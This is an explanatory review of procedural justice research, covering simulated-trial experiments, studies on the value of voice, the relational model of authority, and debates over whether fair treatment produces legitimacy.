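# Do people value fair process apart from its outcomes? The evidence from procedural justice research

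## How did researchers separate a fair procedure from a good result?

Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as judged by the people the decision affects. Distributive justice is the fairness of what those people receive. Early psychological research on justice dealt with outcomes, and several groups of researchers began to study procedures as well only in the 1970s, according to Bobocel and Gosse's *Procedural Justice* (2015). MacCoun reports in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005) that by early 2005 one database of psychology papers held almost 700 whose abstracts contained the phrase "procedural justice".

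Much of this research concerns why people care about procedures. They may value a fair procedure for the results it brings (its instrumental value), as information about something else, such as the authority's character, or for its own sake. Before researchers could choose among these explanations, they had to show that procedures affect people's judgements apart from results.

### The terms

Suppose a driver contests a parking fine before a hearing officer, who can cancel or uphold it. Outcome favourability is how good the result is for her, so cancelling the fine is always more favourable than upholding it. Outcome fairness, the subject of distributive justice, depends on what she did. If she parked illegally and the officer cancels the fine, the result is favourable but undeserved. If she parked legally and has to pay, the result is both unfavourable and unfair. The fairness of the hearing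 is separate from both. The officer might listen to her and study her photographs of the street sign, or might rule from the warden's notes before she speaks. In either case, the officer could cancel or uphold the fine.

Two more terms describe who runs a dispute. Process control is influence over what the decision-maker sees and hears. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, describe it as the extent to which people may present evidence on their own behalf before the decision. Decision control is influence over the decision itself. The driver has process control if she can choose which photographs to show and which witness to call. She has decision control if nothing is final until she agrees to it. MacCoun sorts the common ways of settling a dispute by these two kinds of control, each in an idealised form:

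| Procedure | Who holds process control | Who holds decision control |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The disputants | The disputants |
| Mediation | The disputants, who give up some of it to a mediator | The disputants |
| Adversary trial | The disputants | A third party |
| Autocratic or inquisitorial trial | A third party | A third party |

English and American courts use the adversary model, in which each side's lawyers gather evidence and present a case. In the inquisitorial model, which English-speaking lawyers associate with continental Europe, the judge leads the inquiry.

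### The simulated trials

In ordinary life, the effects of a procedure and its result are hard to separate. A driver who wins may praise the hearing because she won. A careful officer may also reach more correct rulings, so drivers who had a careful hearing may be content because of the ruling, and would have been just as content if a coin toss had produced it. Researchers could not easily distinguish these possibilities from a real attachment to fair hearings by surveying drivers.

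John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, both at the University of North Carolina, staged disputes in which they varied the procedure and the verdict independently. They collected the results in a 1975 monograph, *Procedural Justice: A Psychological Analysis*. One of the central experiments, which Walker, LaTour, Lind and Thibaut published in 1974, simulated a trial for business espionage. According to Diamond and Zeisel's (1977) review of the monograph, the experimenters led some of the accused to believe that they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing either way. Each then went through an adversary or an inquisitorial trial, which ended in a verdict of guilty or not guilty. Afterwards the accused and a group of observers answered questions about their satisfaction and the fairness of the procedure. Both groups favoured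 the adversary trial. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) stress that, in this work, people saw procedures that let disputants argue their case as fairer even when the result was poor.

The design is strong because every procedure occurs with every verdict. Researchers can compare two convicted people, one from each kind of trial. Both got the same result, so the result cannot explain a difference between their ratings, and if chance decided who went through which trial, differences of temperament should even out across the groups. Comparing people who had the same procedure but different verdicts gives the effect of winning. The experimenters also varied what the accused believed about their own guilt, which let them distinguish favourable verdicts from fair ones, since an acquittal is favourable to anyone but only people who believe they are innocent can think they deserved it.

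In a later experiment, reported in *Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts of interest*, Lind, Kurtz and colleagues (1980) led 111 male undergraduates to believe they had been charged with wrongdoing they knew they had not committed. The students went through an adversary or a nonadversary trial and were then told they had been found innocent or guilty. Some rated the trial after hearing the verdict. Others rated it before, so gratitude for an acquittal or resentment at a conviction could not affect their ratings.

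The students saw the adversary procedure as fairer. They also saw the verdict as fairer, more satisfying, more accurate and less biased when it followed an adversary trial. Researchers use the term "fair process effect" for this tendency to respond better to a decision, even an unfavourable one, when the procedure seems fair. Unlike the espionage trial, this experiment cannot show whether a fair procedure softens reactions to an unfavourable verdict or to an unfair one, because a conviction is both for a student who knows that he did nothing wrong.

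An adversary trial also combines several features, and neither experiment shows which of them people like. LaTour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, compared four procedures that differed in these features. The simplest had a single investigator, and the next had two. The third gave the defendant an attorney who was on his side but whom he had not chosen, and the fourth let him choose the attorney. Each of the 99 male participants believed himself innocent and went through one of the procedures, while another 124 men and women observed.

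Defendants' satisfaction with the procedure rose significantly above its level under the single investigator only when all three elements were present: a second attorney, an attorney on the defendant's side, and a free choice of attorney. The same was true of their satisfaction with a guilty verdict. This second result is a strict form of the fair process effect, because these defendants believed they were innocent and had been convicted. Diamond and Zeisel, working from the earlier account in the monograph, report instead that each element raised participants' satisfaction by an equal amount. The two reports are consistent if each element added a similar small gain and only the combined gain was statistically significant. For observers, only the second attorney made a difference.

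Results mattered too. LaTour found that people rated both the procedure and the verdict more favorably after an acquittal. His analysis suggested that the type of procedure affected ratings through the opportunity to present evidence.

### Why would control over the process matter?

None of this shows that people value a procedure for its own sake. Although the design holds constant the verdict a person got, it cannot control for the verdicts he expects that kind of trial to produce. A convicted student may rate the adversary trial higher because he thinks such trials usually reach the right verdict, or because this one gave him a better chance of acquittal.

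Thibaut and Walker themselves favoured an explanation of this sort. They drew on theories of social exchange, which treat outcomes as the main source of satisfaction. As Bobocel and Gosse explain, they argued that disputants want process control because it gives them indirect control over the outcome, which they can use to get an equitable one. On this view, the driver wants to show her photographs because they could help her win the case.

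They developed the argument further in "A Theory of Procedure", a 1978 article that Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* describes and tests. The article divides disputes into two main kinds. In a "cognitive conflict", modelled on scientific inquiry, everyone gains from the correct answer. The aim is truth, and a neutral inquirer who controls the evidence is best placed to find it. In a "conflict of interest", one side gains what the other loses, so the parties will not agree that any one ruling is correct, and the aim is a just division between them. The parties also know more about their own circumstances than the judge does and can present them "with full particularities and contexts". Thibaut and Walker concluded that in conflicts of interest, which they thought included all legal cases, the parties should control the evidence and a third party should decide.

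One of their experiments, described in *Procedure* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976), used the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules before they know their own position. Some participants knew that the available evidence favoured them, some knew that it was against them, and some did not know which side they would be on. All three groups liked the adversary procedure best and bargaining least, with three forms of investigator-led procedure in between. Bargaining gives disputants more control than any other procedure, so a desire for control alone cannot explain the ranking. The ranking fits better with the theory's recommendation that the parties control the evidence and someone else make the decision.

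Self-interest still affected preferences, as an instrumental account predicts. Participants with the evidence on their side liked two of the investigator-led procedures more than participants with a weak case did, and liked adversary trials and bargaining less. Participants who did not know their position preferred procedures that they believed would help the weaker side, provided that both sides could be heard.

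Other results fit the control theory less well. Thibaut and Walker expected disputants to feel less in control when the judge took an active part in the trial, but Diamond and Zeisel report that an active judge made no difference to perceptions of justice. Lind, Lissak and Conlon (1983), in *Decision Control and Process Control Effects on Procedural Fairness Judgments*, placed 119 undergraduates in an apparent conflict with other students and varied how much process control they had and whether the decision was binding. If people value process control only as protection against a bad result, it should matter less to them when the decision is not binding. But the students judged the procedures with high process control fairer whether or not the decision was binding. A defender of the theory can answer that even a nonbinding ruling carries weight and is worth influencing. A harder test, in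 which people have a say but cannot affect the decision at all, came later.

It is also doubtful that the adversary procedure, which people liked best, was the one most likely to find the truth. In one of the programme's earlier experiments, participants played lawyers who earned points either for helping the judge decide accurately or for winning their client's case, and spent points to buy facts. Diamond and Zeisel report that the client's lawyers searched harder when the first facts went against them. But these lawyers passed on to the court almost none of the facts that hurt their client, as Sevier notes, while the lawyers who served the court passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly equal proportion. Another experiment favoured the adversary procedure. The experimenters read some of the decision-makers a series of earlier cases in which the conduct was mostly unlawful, then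 gave everyone fifty statements about a new case, half favouring each side. The earlier cases swayed people less when two opposed presenters delivered the statements than when one presenter delivered them all. Together, these results make accuracy a doubtful reason to prefer adversary trials.

### Leventhal's six rules

Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist, came to procedures from the study of how groups divide rewards. His account covers much more than control over evidence. In a chapter of 1980 he proposed six rules by which people may judge a procedure, which Bobocel and Gosse list and which apply readily to the parking fine:

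- Consistency: the officer treats all drivers alike, this month and next.
- Bias suppression: the officer has no personal interest in the fine and no fixed opinion about people who contest one.
- Accuracy: the ruling rests on as much good information and informed opinion as possible.
- Correctability: the driver can appeal, and someone has the power to reverse a mistake.
- Representativeness: the procedure reflects the concerns of everyone whom it affects. Most researchers place voice, the chance to state one's views or evidence to the decision-maker, under this rule.
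- Ethicality: the procedure is compatible with the moral standards of the person judging it. A driver might object to an officer who searched her private messages to learn where she had been, even if the search proved her right.

Most of this was speculation when Leventhal wrote it. Support came later. In a 1986 study, for example, Jerald Greenberg asked managers what had made their own performance evaluations fair or unfair. Their answers included consistent standards, the ability to appeal, and two-way communication, which has no rule of its own on Leventhal's list. Leventhal thought the importance of each rule would vary with the setting.

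Leventhal agreed with Thibaut and Walker that people care about fair procedures because these make fair outcomes more likely. The two accounts differ over how closely judgements of procedure and outcome are tied. Leventhal held that people's view of an outcome depends on their view of the procedure. Thibaut and Walker treated the two kinds of fairness as independent in fact, since a flawed trial can convict a guilty person, but recognised that they overlap in people's perceptions.

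### What the early criticism damaged

Thibaut and Walker believed their experiments showed that the Anglo-American trial was superior to the continental one, and they used the results to argue for adversary hearings on disputed disability benefits, teacher dismissals and student suspensions. Diamond and Zeisel admired the ingenuity of the work but rejected this use of it. They pointed out that the participants were college students, who may be less willing than other adults to hand power to a third party. Their main reservation was about the inquisitorial condition.

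Diamond and Zeisel wrote that continental courts are basically adversarial. Prosecution and defence oppose each other, and the lawyers suggest most of the evidence and may ask their own questions once the judge has finished. The experiments at times replaced this with a judge who learned the facts only by questioning the parties and who decided alone when he had heard enough, which Diamond and Zeisel called a parody of the real thing. LaTour and colleagues describe the German civil judge as having more control than Diamond and Zeisel's account suggests. He alone sets the order of the evidence, and he chooses the experts and asks most of the questions. But even in their description, he works from allegations that the parties have put in writing.

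Robert Hayden and Jill Anderson made a similar objection in a 1979 critique and again in a comment, *Questions of Validity and Drawing Conclusions from Simulation Studies in Procedural Justice* (1981). Pauline Houlden, whose plea bargaining experiment was one of their targets, summarises their position in *A Philosophy of Science Perspective on the Validity of Research Conclusions* (1981). On her account, they held that research lacking "structural, sociological, and conceptual verisimilitude" cannot support conclusions about policy. She replied that they had misunderstood what theory is and when an experiment needs to replicate reality.

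Her reply defends the causal finding well but the comparison between legal systems poorly. An experimenter testing whether process control affects judgements of fairness needs procedures that differ in process control, and exaggerating the difference makes the test more sensitive. But a test of whether American courts are fairer than German ones has to use the actual differences between them, which Diamond and Zeisel thought moderate. Students in England, France and Germany shared the American preference, but they chose among the same stylised models.

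Later research has further weakened the case for adversary trials. MacCoun cites work in which people rated inquisitorial-style procedures more favourably when these gave them a chance to speak, which suggests that being heard matters more than the contest between lawyers. Sevier found that the public does not regard all legal cases as conflicts of interest. His participants saw a murder case in which the killer's identity was disputed as far more a matter of truth than of justice. They were also more willing to accept a tribunal's authority when its procedure suited the dispute, such as an inquisitorial procedure for a question of fact.

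These objections don't undermine the comparison between people who received the same verdict. Convicted defendants who could choose their own attorney were more satisfied than those who faced a single investigator, whether or not either procedure resembles a real court. But if the experiment exaggerated the contrast between the procedures, it may also have exaggerated the size of that difference. The participants were students, and MacCoun grants that findings from artificial experiments may not generalise, but this doubt doesn't prove that a finding fails elsewhere. Only studies of other people in real disputes can settle that question.

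## Do people value a say that cannot change the decision?

Thibaut and Walker thought that disputants want to speak because speaking helps them get a good result. Suppose the hearing officer tells the driver when she arrives that he has already upheld her fine and the ruling is final, but he offers to hear her anyway, and she shows him her photographs. If she wanted a hearing only for the chance to win, she should think this procedure no fairer than being sent home. But she should value it as much as a hearing before the ruling if all she wanted was the recognition of having an official listen. Recognition is central to the relational model, the best-known noninstrumental account, in which people take a chance to speak as a sign of their standing in a group.

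An experimenter can test whether people value a say for its influence, for the recognition it gives them, or for both by comparing people who have no say, a say after the decision, or a say before it. If only influence counts, only the early say should raise ratings of fairness. If only recognition counts, the early and late say should raise them equally. If both count, the late say should raise ratings and the early say should raise them more.

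### The ten schedules

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, made this comparison with 179 undergraduates. The students' task was to draw up schedules, and an experimenter set them a goal for how many to complete. Everyone ended up with a goal of 10. The design was three by three: the researchers crossed the three voice conditions with three levels of information, so that students received information relevant to the task, irrelevant information or none. Relevant information made the procedure seem fairer, and irrelevant information did not. The voice conditions produced these average ratings of procedural fairness:

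| Condition | How the experimenter set the goal | Mean fairness rating |
|---|---|---|
| No voice | Announced a goal of 10 | 2.43 |
| Voice after the decision | Announced a goal of 10, then asked for opinions that could not change it | 3.15 |
| Voice before the decision | Proposed 12, asked for opinions, then set the goal at 10 | 3.70 |

Letting students speak after the decision raised the average by 0.72, and letting them speak before it added another 0.55. So more than half of the total gain of 1.27 came from a say that could not change the goal. The two increases are consistent with students caring about both influence and recognition.

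The experiment doesn't support treating the 0.72 as purely the noninstrumental value of voice and the 0.55 as purely its instrumental value. Only the students with an early say saw the goal come down from 12 to 10. Ten schedules may seem light to someone who was expecting twelve, so these students may have thought they got a better result than the others did, although the goal was the same. They also had proof that the experimenter had listened. They might have rated the procedure lower if he had heard them out and kept the goal at 12. Part of the 0.55 could even come from recognition, since asking for people's views after settling the matter shows less respect than asking before.

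The 0.72 figure is less vulnerable to this problem because neither of the groups it compares saw the goal change, but it has a different problem.

### Did the students believe that they had no influence?

Students who spoke after the decision knew that the goal was fixed, yet they reported feeling more control than students who had no say. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, note that people who speak after a decision often think their words may still affect the result. The driver, for example, might hope that the officer will relent after seeing the street sign. Defenders of the instrumental account can therefore argue that it explains some of the 0.72 as well.

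Lind, Kanfer and Earley estimated how much of the effect depended on this feeling of control. The voice conditions accounted for 19% of the variation in students' fairness ratings. After the researchers statistically removed the part of the ratings that felt control could predict, the share fell to 3%, which was still statistically significant. On these figures, felt control accounts for about five sixths of the effect. The researchers concluded that both instrumental and noninstrumental concerns affected the ratings.

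This calculation, called a mediation analysis, tests whether the data fit a chain in which voice gives people a sense of control, which in turn makes the procedure seem fair. The data fit that chain well for most of the effect. But the experimenters assigned only who could speak and then measured how much control students felt, so the link between felt control and fairness is only a correlation. Feeling respected might itself lead a student to report more control. Adjusting for felt control would then also remove some of the effect of respect, and .03 would understate the noninstrumental part.

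The .03 remainder could also be too high. A questionnaire measures felt control imperfectly, so some or all of the remainder could be a desire for influence that the questions failed to pick up. And felt control isn't purely instrumental, since a person may enjoy a sense of control without expecting a better result from it. The analysis is strong evidence that control matters, but it can't provide a reliable estimate of the effect that remains without it.

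### Having the chance to speak, and speaking

*Voice Content*, a master's thesis by Menke (1990), summarises two earlier studies that also found value in a say without influence. Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick (1985) found that people with more process control judged procedures to be fairer, and that the difference was as large among people with little decision control as among people with a lot. They concluded that voice has a "value-expressive" side, meaning that people value stating their views apart from any effect on the decision. But this evidence was correlational. Officials who let people talk may also be more polite or careful, and people may be responding to that. An experiment by Musante, Gilbert and Thibaut (1983) is less open to this objection. Participants who could express their views thought both the procedure and the decision fairer, whether or not those views would affect the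 decision.

Menke's own experiment also supports a role for influence. He asked 104 students to imagine that they worked for a package delivery company. They read about their past performance, watched a video of an appraisal meeting and wrote comments on a form. Menke separately varied whether the comments were likely to do any good and whether the manager in the video was considerate. Students rated the procedure as fairer when their comments were likely to do some good, and also when the manager was considerate. Menke also expected students whose comments were futile to write about their feelings and values instead of arguing their case, but he found no such difference. As in the schedules experiment, they may not have fully accepted that their comments were futile, or they may have found it natural to argue a case anyway, but it is hard to tell because they were playing a part.

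If people value voice because speaking their mind is satisfying, those who speak should benefit more than those who only had the chance to. Avery (2000) tested this in *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates that varied whether they had an opportunity to speak and whether speaking could make a difference. Having the opportunity predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. This counts against the idea that voice works by letting people unburden themselves.

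This finding does much less to show whether people value a say for the influence it gives them or for the recognition. People who choose not to speak could still value the opportunity, either as a sign of respect or as a chance to influence the decision if they see a need. Avery also found that students were more likely to speak when they thought it would do some good, even though speaking did not affect their ratings. These results call for some caution because the students chose whether to speak, and those who did may have differed from those who kept quiet.

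### When a say makes things worse

Robert Folger, the psychologist who introduced the term "voice" into this research, found both the benefit of having a say and its main risk. *Young children are more willing to accept group decisions* (Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello, 2018) describes his 1977 experiment. Ten-year-old boys worked for a reward, and another child their age, the "manager", divided it. Only some of the boys could tell the manager how they wanted it divided. When the manager kept the larger share, the boys who had a say were more satisfied with what they got. They also rated the procedure as fairer, even when the shares were equal.

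Menke cites the same experiment, together with a 1979 follow-up by Folger, Rosenfield, Grove and Corkran, for an opposite result known as the frustration effect. People who have a say but then get repeated bad results, or see evidence that the decision-maker is biased, can react worse than people who had no say. They can easily excuse one bad result, since the decision-maker may have listened and honestly disagreed, but after several, or after signs of bias, the invitation to speak starts to look like a sham.

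Menke counts the frustration effect as evidence for the instrumental account, because voice loses its benefit once people see that it has no influence. But losing that benefit should only leave people as content as if nobody had asked them, and the frustration effect leaves them less content. The invitation may have raised their hopes and made the bad result more disappointing, which would fit an instrumental account. Or they may have felt insulted at being asked and then ignored, which is closer to the relational model. The same reasoning suggests why the students in the schedules experiment did not react this way. The experimenter told them openly that the goal would stand, so he made no promise that he could break, and they faced only one decision.

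Grocke and colleagues found something similar in much younger children. They had 160 children aged three and five play a game with two puppets in which the group had to choose between two sets of stickers. One set gave every player two stickers, and the other gave the child only one. The puppets always chose the unequal set. In one version they ignored the child, and in a second they asked for the child's opinion and then overruled it. In a third they also gave a reason, such as a birthday, and in a fourth they gave a reason and asked the child to agree.

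The three-year-olds protested less than the five-year-olds when the puppets ignored them, but more when the puppets asked for their opinion. Grocke and colleagues suggest that the younger children did not expect a say until someone offered them one, and then minded when it had no effect. Children of both ages protested less when the puppets had asked them to agree. But agreeing involves more than having a say, because a child who has just said yes has less reason to complain. The researchers also left out three children who repeatedly refused to agree, who were probably the most likely to protest.

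Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996), in *Elaborating Procedural Fairness*, reviewed studies that had cast doubt on the importance of voice and traced some of the negative results to a design that confounded voice with something else. In three experiments that corrected this flaw, people favoured the procedures that gave them the most voice. The frustration effect is a narrower finding that depends on what people learn after they have spoken. De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012), in *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, likewise expect harm in workplaces when employees perceive that managers never meant to consider their views.

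### How large is the effect?

Hildreth and colleagues ran two experiments that give a more recent estimate. In the first, 129 students listed as many uses as they could for a cardboard box, knowing that a judge would award $5 to the more creative half of them. Some then explained in writing why their ideas deserved to win. The experimenter told the others that participants normally wrote such an explanation but that they would skip this step, and had them write about their home towns instead. Exactly half would win in any case, so giving everyone a say could not improve everyone's chances.

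Students with a say nevertheless expected to do better. They also rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. Having a say accounted for 3.2% of the variation in fairness ratings, and for 2.9% in a second experiment with 355 participants. In both, people with and without a say differed by roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is a modest effect. The share in the schedules experiment was much larger, at 19%. Part of that gap may come from the lowered goal, which gave students in the schedules experiment a concession as well as a say.

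The larger experiment also included people who had no say and were told nothing about one. Their average rating was 6.28, compared with 6.09 for people who learned that they were missing a usual step and 6.58 for people with a say. When Hildreth and colleagues compared each no-voice group with the people who had a say, only the difference from the group openly refused one was clearly significant. People may resent being refused a say more than they like being given one, but the experiment doesn't settle this because the two no-voice groups did not differ significantly from each other. Once participants knew the results, winning affected their general reactions more than having had a say did (effect sizes of .07 and .02).

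Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska (2017), in *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-makers*, found that having a say affected behaviour as well as questionnaire answers. In their economic experiment, people who could state an opinion before an impartial authority decided were kinder to that authority afterwards, whatever the decision had been. The creativity contests also gave people their say before the decision, so none of these studies repeats the comparison between an early and a late say. Preregistered replications of that comparison, with the methods and analysis fixed in advance, are hard to find. A better version would give all participants the same goal without lowering it for anyone, and would check whether those who spoke late believed that they could still change it.

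The creativity contests directly test one instrumental explanation, that people like having a say because it makes them expect to win. If that were right, those expectations should account for the higher fairness ratings. They did not in either experiment, and in the first, expecting to win had almost no correlation with thinking the procedure fair. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the instrumental theory. In Thibaut and Walker's version, however, disputants want an equitable result. A contestant may think that an explanation will help the judge score everyone accurately without becoming confident that she will win, and the experiments did not measure that belief separately.

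Feeling valued and respected was a better explanation. In the second experiment, it statistically accounted for much of the difference between people with a say and people openly refused one, but not for the difference between people with a say and people who had heard nothing about one. The limits of mediation analysis apply here too. Participants rated respect and fairness in the same sitting, and the two ratings were closely correlated (.67), so the questions may partly have measured the same impression.

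## Why do neutrality and respectful treatment matter to people?

The creativity contests suggested that people value having a say partly because it makes them feel respected. But it isn't obvious why the respect of a contest organiser, who is a stranger, should matter. In 1988 the social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed an answer, the group-value model, which they extended in 1992 into the relational model of authority.

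### What treatment reveals about standing

The model starts from people's dependence on groups. MacCoun explains that cooperation brings people things they could not get alone, but requires them to give up some control to others, who may then neglect them, discriminate against them or shut them out. People also draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to (Huo, Smith and colleagues, 1996). So they have practical and personal reasons to want to know whether a group regards them as full members.

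People can't directly observe how their group regards them, but they can observe how its representatives behave. Smith (1998) describes people's interest in how authorities treat them as a search for information about themselves. If the hearing officer sneers at the driver while she shows him her photographs, she may conclude that the city looks down on people like her, even if he then cancels the fine.

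Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, define the three judgements that matter most:

- Neutrality is the belief that decisions rest on a full, open and accurate assessment of the facts.
- Trust in benevolence, which earlier work called trustworthiness, is the belief that the authority is willing to consider one's needs and is trying to be fair.
- Status recognition, or standing, is the feeling that the authority has shown one the dignity and respect due to a full member of the group.

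Leventhal's rules already covered much of neutrality and trustworthiness. MacCoun regards standing as the model's most distinctive contribution.

Researchers usually class this account as noninstrumental, but it treats fair procedure largely as information. The driver values courtesy because it is evidence of her standing, and she may want standing for its own sake or because full members get a better share of the group's benefits. Neutrality and trust are even harder to separate from outcomes, since a driver who parked legally has a selfish reason to want an impartial officer. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* examines this overlap. In its first study, Salvadorans judged their government and a procedure for seeking redress for violations of their rights. Trust, neutrality and standing affected their fairness judgements through concern for both resources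 and relationships. A correlation between neutrality and perceived fairness is therefore weak evidence for the relational model.

Better evidence comes from studies of conditions that should make people care more about their standing. MacCoun cites studies in which procedures had stronger effects when researchers drew attention to people's status, when people felt included in the group, and when they scored high on a "need to belong" scale. People whom authorities treated badly also lost some self-esteem. If people cared only about winning, we would not expect this pattern.

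Lind, Tyler and Huo tested whether the model also explains the value of voice. They asked 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong to recall a recent dispute, and in a second study had American and Japanese students rate ways of settling an imaginary one. In both studies, the three relational judgements appeared to account for the link between voice and perceived fairness. Trust also mattered more when a third party was involved. The researchers had predicted this because people have more reason to worry about the motives of someone with power over their dispute. But an instrumental theory could make the same prediction, since a malevolent arbitrator can cost people money.

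### From fair treatment to obedience

Authorities cannot please everyone, because judges have to convict some defendants and police officers have to issue fines. If public support depended on favorable results, each of these decisions would reduce it. Tyler argued that fair treatment protects authorities from this loss by strengthening legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience. In his view, people who hold this belief accept decisions and obey the law with less need for threats.

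*The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience* (Tyler, 1984) reported an early test. Tyler's team approached defendants leaving traffic and misdemeanour court in Evanston, Illinois, and later interviewed 121 of them (57%) by telephone. About a third of those interviewed had been acquitted or had their cases dismissed, and most of the rest had been fined or put on probation. The interviewers asked them how fair the result was, how it compared with what they had expected and with what others received, and how "just and impartial" the procedures were.

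Results alone, measured in these ways, explained 30% of the variation in ratings of the judge. The two fairness judgements explained 70%, and adding results explained nothing more. The same was true of ratings of the court system, though fairness explained only 24% of the variation there. Results still affected defendants' views of the judge indirectly, because those who did well, or better than they expected, were more likely to think the process had been fair.

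The 70% figure is also inflated. Two of the six questions used to rate the judge were about how fair he was, so the rating partly measured the same thing as its predictor. The question about the court system was only about how good a job the courts were doing, so 24% is more credible. In that analysis, the fairness of the procedure had a significant effect, but the fairness of the result did not.

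When Tyler considered all the features of the trial together, the only ones that affected how fair the procedure seemed were whether the judge took enough time over the case and whether he seemed unbiased. Control over the evidence and over the decision had no significant effect, which favours the relational model over Thibaut and Walker's. But when interviewers asked defendants an open question about what had been fair or unfair, the most common answer, given by 26%, was the opportunity to present evidence.

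Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law* used a panel study, which questioned the same Chicago-area residents more than once. MacCoun reports that residents' views of how fair the police and courts were predicted their later compliance with the law. This link was significantly stronger than the one between earlier compliance and later views, which suggested that views of fairness came first.

Tyler and Yuen Huo's 2002 study of Californians' encounters with legal authorities distinguished accepting a decision from complying with it. MacCoun reports the results as standardised coefficients. A coefficient of .46 for trust means that the model predicts a difference of .46 standard deviations in acceptance between two people who differ by one standard deviation in trust but are alike on the other measures.

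| Predictor | Acceptance of the decision | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the authority | .46 | .12 |
| Fair treatment | .32 | .06 |
| Fairness of the outcome | .09 | .07 |

Trust and treatment predicted acceptance much better than the fairness of the outcome did, but nothing predicted compliance well. Tyler and Huo explain that fear of punishment can make people comply with decisions they don't accept. Another possibility is that acceptance and trust are both favourable attitudes to the same encounter, so people who report one tend to report the other.

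A study of lawsuits avoids part of this problem because it recorded a decision with money at stake. In *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993) followed people and companies whose cases federal courts had sent to arbitration. Either side could reject the award and go to trial. According to MacCoun, the data came from courts in nine states, and the decision to accept the award was more strongly associated with how fair litigants thought the procedure was (.47) than with the size of the award (.20). Companies also relied heavily on fairness judgements.

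Even here, the two influences are not fully separate, because much or all of the effect of litigants' satisfaction with the award was indirect, through their judgement of the procedure. A disappointing award may have made the hearing seem less fair. If so, the .47 partly reflects their reaction to the award.

### Choosing a procedure and judging it afterwards

Most of these surveys were of people who had already been through a procedure. Tyler, Huo and Lind (1999), in *The Two Psychologies of Conflict Resolution*, argue that people use different standards when they choose a procedure than when they evaluate it afterwards. Across four studies, they compared how well a favourable result and good treatment predicted people's choices beforehand and their reactions afterwards. The table gives the standardised coefficients; those smaller than .10 were not statistically significant.

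| Participants | Choice: result | Choice: treatment | Reaction: result | Reaction: treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 774 students in the US, Germany and Hong Kong | .54 | .17 | .27 | .30 |
| 346 students in the US and Japan | .47 | .16 | .18 | .50 |
| Injured Americans (305 who considered a claim, 223 who received money) | .12 | .05 | −.06 | .54 |
| 409 employees in Chicago, with two imagined dismissals | .51 and .64 | .03 and .04 | .17 | .40 |

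In all four studies, the expected result was the better predictor of choices. Afterwards, treatment was the better predictor in three studies and about equal to the result in the other. Tyler and colleagues explain the difference by a "myth of self-interest", an idea from the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner. In their account, people believe that material gain will make them happy, so they choose the procedure they expect to gain the most from, and find out only later how much their treatment affects them. This would explain why disputants are reluctant to choose mediation but tend to like it once they have tried it.

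The four studies differ more than the table suggests. The students chose between ways of handling an imaginary dispute but judged a real one, which in the second study was a meeting with a professor. The injured people had to recall their earlier expectations, and for them the difference between .12 and .05 was not significant. For the employees, the reaction measured was whether they had thought of going to court over a supervisor's decision. They may have wanted to complain about the supervisor's bad treatment itself, so this is little evidence of how they would judge a court. The treatment scales also covered whether the other side had considered people's views and wishes, which would matter even to someone who cared only about the result.

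People do not always choose by results, however. MacCoun describes a New Jersey programme of the 1980s that offered arbitration hearings in small car accident cases. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45%, and litigants' most common reason for wanting a hearing was to tell their side of the story. Still, the shift towards treatment appears among students, injured people and employees, so asking people in advance which procedure they want may understate how much their treatment will matter to them later.

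### Does fair treatment produce legitimacy?

The experiments described earlier show that procedures can change how fair people think a decision is. Tyler also claims that perceived fairness leads to legitimacy, but most of the evidence comes from surveys that measured both at the same time, so the causation could run the other way. A driver who already respects the city's officials may see a brusque hearing as efficient, while one who despises them may see it as an insult. Tyler acknowledged in the courtroom study that defendants with favourable attitudes to the court might be more likely to feel fairly treated.

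James Gibson, a political scientist, made this objection in 1989. MacCoun reports that, in a national American survey, Gibson found a correlation of .42 between perceived procedural fairness and legitimacy, and one of .15 between legitimacy and acceptance of decisions. The correlation between fairness and acceptance was .05, which was not significant. Gibson argued that legitimacy causes perceived fairness. *The Origins and Consequences of Procedural Fairness* (1990), a review essay, notes that he thought his method might explain why he found no link between fairness and acceptance. He later added that ordinary citizens can hardly judge how fairly the Supreme Court proceeds when they don't know how it works.

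Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied in 1991 that fairness and acceptance should be only weakly correlated if, as in Tyler's chain, fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy. The expected correlation is then the product of the other two correlations, .42 × .15, or about .06. Gibson's figures are therefore compatible with Tyler's chain, but they are equally compatible with Gibson's own view, since the expected correlation would be the same if legitimacy caused both perceived fairness and acceptance. The direction of causation cannot be determined from these correlations. MacCoun concluded in 2005 that it almost surely runs both ways.

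Shared wording is a problem here as well. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020), in *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, removed the statement "Overall, the police are honest" from a widely used legitimacy scale because it seemed to describe fair conduct. The concepts themselves may also overlap. The criminologists Anthony Bottoms and Justice Tankebe hold that fair procedure is part of what makes an authority legitimate. If so, a correlation between the two is not evidence that one causes the other. Schaap and Saarikkomäki (2022), in *Rethinking police procedural justice*, similarly criticize researchers' measures for blurring the line between process and outcome.

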